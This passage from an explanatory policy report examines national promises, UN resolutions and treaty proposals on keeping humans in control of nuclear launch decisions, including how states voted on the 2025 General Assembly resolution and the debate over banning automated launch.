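Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is worth 10 units and the chance of discovery is 10%. If discovery would do 50 units of damage through lost trust and sanctions, the expected damage is 5 and the government goes ahead. If a public promise raised the damage to 150 units, the expected damage would be 15 and the government would hold back. With a 1% chance of discovery, the expected damage would be only 1.5, and the government would go ahead despite the promise. This illustrates why a promise restrains a government only if discovery is likely enough.

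A state that automated its launch system to coerce others would have to tell them about it, so a ban on automated nuclear threats would be easier to enforce than a ban on all automated launch systems. Other states might not know whether the system was real, but they would know who had made the threat and could punish it even if it was a bluff.

The promise also has some effect inside a government. An officer or contractor can cite it when objecting to an automatic mode, and a minister who wants one has to explain why the country should break its word. The promise matters least to a leader who expects to lose a war or be overthrown within days, because the damage from being caught breaking it is small compared with what he already stands to lose.

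According to Su and colleagues, some officials from countries without nuclear weapons have privately raised another objection to the principle, that emphasizing human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Even if every safeguard on human control worked, a president with hours to think, independent reports and a perfect understanding of the software could still order an unprovoked attack.

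## What states have promised and what they are negotiating

The United States, Britain, France and China have each promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. None of these promises is legally binding, and China's covers much less of the command system than the other three. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command systems, but apparently no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

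### The wording of the promises

In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security, led by Eric Schmidt, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration then promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, to keep a human in the loop for decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The promise appears in a paragraph on unintended escalation. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official, told ChinaTalk that no other official nuclear power had adopted such a policy before.

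The United States, Britain and France made nearly the same promise in a joint UN working paper that year. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. That arguably makes the promise broader, because it covers any machine. By most accounts, Perimeter runs on ground sensors and fixed rules, so a promise about AI alone might not apply to it.

China made its promise on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and both governments affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Vaddi, American officials had worked for a couple of years to get this sentence, but he would not call it an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, so either could abandon the policy without having to withdraw from an agreement.

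| Promise | Made by | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | National policy, which a later president can change |
| Joint working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
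| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, in two separate accounts |

The Western promises apply before the decision, when officers assess warnings and prepare advice, and after it, when crews transmit and carry out the order. China's promise applies only to the decision, so China could let a program both write its leader's entire briefing and send his order to the missiles without breaking its promise.

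The difference matters most for a dead hand. A leader could claim to have made the decision by switching the system on. That might satisfy the Chinese wording but not the Western one, under which a person would also have to take part in launching the missiles, because the launch is critical to carrying out the decision.

The Western wording also has a weakness, because it does not define "critical". On a strict reading, an officer would have to approve every missile track that warning software discards as false, since a wrongly discarded track could be a real attack. The software would then save very little time. On a loose reading, a program could do nearly all the assessment as long as an officer relayed the result.

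### Whether the Trump administration has kept the policy

A posture review does not bind the next president, so since January 2025 the 2022 promise has depended on Donald Trump's administration. The clearest evidence of its position comes from the officers who run the nuclear forces. Shanahan reports that in March 2025 General Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". According to Kimball, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command said a year later that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it analyse vast streams of data.

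These statements are compatible, and neither suggests that the administration wants a machine to order a launch. But they do not show that it has kept the whole promise. The 2022 wording requires a person in the loop for every critical step in informing a president's decision, and analysing data is part of informing that decision. It is unclear whether an officer who receives a finished analysis from a program meets that standard.

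The administration also voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject. That vote is weak evidence that the administration has dropped the policy, because Britain and France voted the same way.

### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 about a United Nations resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It submitted the draft that October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the document's catalogue entry. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December.

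In the final text of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control, explain how it works in practice, and rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. They also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the provisional agenda for the autumn 2026 session, where governments can propose a new text but do not have to agree on one.

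General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even the word "demands" creates no legal duty. The text also set up no new negotiating body. Mexico stressed this when it introduced the draft in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The resolution still goes further than the existing promises. It covers the whole command system, with or without AI, and it asks governments to show how they put their policies into practice. However, the request to publish policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon states", which in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty means only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the term has the same meaning here, the request does not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though the general demand for human control does.

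### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, and so must India and Pakistan if the commentary counts them as nuclear weapons states.

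On the same day, the Assembly voted on resolutions about military AI in general and about autonomous weapons. In the table, "not opposed" means a state voted in favour or did not vote.

| | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain, France | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
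| China | Abstained | Not opposed | Abstained |
| India, Pakistan | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| Whole Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | 118, 9, 44 | 167, 5, 5 | 164, 6, 7 |

Britain and France voted against only the nuclear resolution, which suggests that they object to its text or to discussing nuclear command in the Assembly, rather than to UN work on military AI in general. American opposition is broader and more recent. When the First Committee voted on military AI in 2024, the United Nations recorded only North Korea and Russia against. The United States voted in favour that year but against in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Its delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

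That explanation concerned the general resolution. France gave a joint explanation on the nuclear one for itself, Britain and the United States. Judging by the three governments' own promises, one likely difficulty was that the resolution asked them to answer for the whole system and to inform other states about their safeguards, whereas they had promised human involvement in actions critical to "sovereign decisions", a phrase that leaves each government to judge what is critical.

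Some states also opposed putting the subject on the next year's agenda. The Assembly voted on this separately, with eight states against and 44 abstaining, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

### The arguments over the resolution

Before the committee vote, Russia's delegate argued that governments should not separate AI in nuclear forces from the rest of strategic stability, and that the subject is so sensitive that nuclear-armed states should discuss it mainly among themselves. He also called the resolution premature because governments have no shared definition of artificial intelligence or human control, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations.

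The point about definitions is partly right, and Su and colleagues found the same vagueness. But governments usually reach shared definitions by negotiating them, and the resolution called for such common understandings. Russia's argument would be a good reason to start with a modest text, but Mexico's text was already modest.

Russia also has a point about who should discuss the subject. Only nuclear-armed states can change their command systems, and Australia, which voted for the resolution, called those states integral to any future discussion. But a nuclear war started by mistake would also kill people in countries without nuclear weapons, so those countries have a reasonable claim to be heard. The case for leaving the subject to the nuclear powers is also weaker because the major ones are not known to be holding talks on it.

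Other governments shared the resolution's aim but disliked parts of the text. Their comments appear in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not explain what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular, or how any follow-up would work.

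Switzerland also abstained on a paragraph that lists malfunction, exploitation and intrusion among the technical limits of AI. It argued that these are mostly problems of computers in general. The American false alarms of June 1980 support this view, because a faulty chip caused them and a rule against AI would not have prevented that.

Egypt had the opposite complaint. It supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland credited the changes for its vote, but they won no votes from the states whose weapons the resolution concerns. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also calls the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear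 states.

### The states outside the existing promises

In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly took note of the promises by the United States, China, Britain and France and urged other states to make similar ones. It cited no promises from the other five nuclear-armed states.

Russia's position is the best documented of the five. General Karakayev rejected machine decisions only for now, and Russia has Perimeter. If officers in a bunker make Perimeter's final decision, Russia could probably accept a promise worded like China's without changing anything. The Western wording would be harder because it might also cover the sensors and relays those officers rely on to learn what has happened.

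Israel has never officially acknowledged that it has nuclear weapons, and publishing a policy on how it commands them would amount to an admission. It could vote for a general principle without admitting that it has them, but it voted against all three resolutions.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. This may describe a standing order to officers rather than an automated system, but it is the closest any government has come to announcing automated retaliation. During the committee's debate, North Korea's delegate objected to other drafts, saying that no resolution should put his country's nuclear status up for discussion. A government that takes this position is unlikely to explain its launch procedures.

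India told the committee that its doctrine is to keep a minimum deterrent and never use nuclear weapons first. That doctrine reduces the need for a fast launch but does not limit how India might automate retaliation. Pakistan, explaining its votes on humanitarian and ethical resolutions, said that debates about nuclear weapons should not sidestep the security concerns of states that rely on them. The same reasoning would make Pakistan wary of outside rules for its command system.

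### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every few years to review it, and the 2025 resolution encouraged discussion of AI at such meetings. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The parties therefore adopted no common position on AI in nuclear command.

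Even an agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had limited reach, because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. India said in the 2025 debate that there was no question of its joining as a state without nuclear weapons, and Pakistan said it was not bound by anything the review conferences decide. The treaty is useful on this subject mainly because its members include Russia as well as the four states that have already made promises.

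### Why the talks on autonomous weapons leave out nuclear launch

The best-known negotiation on military autonomy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention covers only conventional arms, so a rule adopted under it could apply to a drone carrying explosives but not to a nuclear missile or the computers that order its launch.

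Drafts from the convention's expert group have focused on weapons that can select and attack a target without further human action. They would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate. A nuclear dead hand does not fit this model well, because people choose its targets in advance and the danger lies in who or what decides to launch.

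Supporters of new rules have tried to speed up the talks from outside. In December 2024 the General Assembly mandated informal consultations in New York (Klare 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In its 2025 resolution the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026 and said machines choosing and killing their own targets would cross "a moral red line".

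According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), around 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the main opponents were the United States, Russia and Israel, which are also major arms producers. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* reports that American officials oppose regulation partly because they fear a major war with China and do not want to limit their ability to fight one. It also describes a widespread belief that great powers cannot trust their competitors to obey such rules. There is more reason for that distrust with drones, which might win battles for a country that cheated, than with a secret dead hand.

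The convention's members held a week-long review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep discussing possible rules for up to two more years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as watered down and notes that it left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

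Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but regretted that states had failed to review how well members were carrying out the existing convention. Campaigners blamed Russia for much of the obstruction, and one, Beatrice Fihn, said governments had put the problem off for another two years. Both assessments are defensible. The talks survived a conference that could have ended them. But thirteen months after the Assembly's resolution would already be a generous wait for a treaty that the largest arms producers oppose, and the new mandate allows nearly twice that.

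A binding agreement on conventional weapons could still affect nuclear risk. It might cover drones and software used to find missile launchers and attack them with conventional explosives. If the rules required a person to approve each target, an army would be less likely to destroy part of a rival's nuclear force by mistake. But a rule written to protect civilians would not necessarily reduce that risk, because a missile truck in a forest is a legitimate military target.

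### Summits and voluntary declarations

Governments have also written voluntary texts outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, the first in The Hague in 2023. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI there and invited other states to endorse it.

The American draft asked governments to keep people in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions, in almost the same words as the 2022 working paper. Shanahan found that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. States that endorsed it therefore promised nothing about nuclear command. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, about sixty states endorsed a non-binding document that called for human control of nuclear use. China did not endorse that document, but two months later, in Lima, China accepted the shorter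 sentence.

These texts have spread a common vocabulary, and governments that have used a phrase several times may find it harder to oppose. But most of the countries that endorsed the Seoul document have no nuclear weapons, so the number of endorsements is weak evidence of how nuclear weapons would be launched.

In October 2026 Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, warned that military AI was increasingly pushing out human judgement. According to ČT24, the news service of Czech public television, he said there were signs that this was also happening with nuclear weapons. ČT24's report gives no examples. His warning fits Strategic Command's statement that AI is now integral to its work, but that statement concerns data analysis. Neither is evidence that a government has handed a launch decision to AI.

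Geiss also considered rivalry between states a serious obstacle to regulation, so the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be important. Its negotiators could settle whether the Lima sentence covers warning, advice and the transmission of orders, but only if both governments agree to discuss nuclear command. Even an unpublished answer would help, because each government could compare it with what its intelligence services observed.

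### Whether to negotiate a treaty against automated launch

Some researchers, including Schwartz and Horowitz, want states to go beyond political promises and agree to ban automated nuclear launch. Shanahan thinks a formal agreement on AI and launch authority is unlikely soon, but he favours public commitments and talks at every level.

States that want binding rules can argue that a political promise may disappear after a single election or change of leader. The American promise has already passed to an administration that did not make it. To leave a treaty, a government would have to withdraw openly, usually after giving notice, which would warn other states that its policy was changing.

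States that prefer political promises can answer that a treaty may take years to negotiate and that the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. The Lima sentence took about two years and needed no ratification. A promise can also cover advice and warning in general terms, whereas treaty negotiators would have to define exactly which software was allowed. They might end up with a narrow ban on launch that did not cover the more likely dangers.

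A narrow ban could at least avoid Russia's difficulty with definitions by describing the forbidden act instead of defining artificial intelligence. For example, states could agree never to operate a system that can launch a nuclear weapon without a person ordering that launch after the attack it responds to has begun.

This wording would forbid the fully automatic trigger that Surikov designed and the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Perimeter could remain if officers do make the final decision. Britain's letters of last resort could also remain, since they leave the launch to a submarine captain. A launch on warning would remain legal, since the attack would have begun when the enemy fired. A president could also legally approve a launch after 30 seconds, based on one computer's recommendation.

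Agreeing on who takes part would be harder than agreeing on the wording. Non-nuclear states could negotiate a treaty by themselves, as they did with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By October 2025, 95 states had signed that treaty and 74 had become parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined. In the 2025 debate, Pakistan and India said it did not bind them, and Israel denied that it reflected any wider legal rule. A treaty against automated launch negotiated without the nuclear-armed states might strengthen the stigma against such systems, but it would not legally bind any state able to build one.

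An agreement among the nuclear powers would cover the right weapons but could leave other countries with no say and little information. The two approaches could work together, though verification would remain weak. The General Assembly could keep asking for published policies while the United States, Russia and China negotiated the ban. Britain and France could join easily, since they have already promised more than the ban would require.

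Russia is the most important state to persuade, because it has the best-known semi-automatic launch system, Perimeter, and voted against the Assembly's resolution. The proposed wording would let Russia keep Perimeter as long as its officers remain part of the system. If Russia refused those terms, that would suggest that it wanted to keep the option of removing the officers, or that it would not accept any outside rule on how it launches nuclear weapons.
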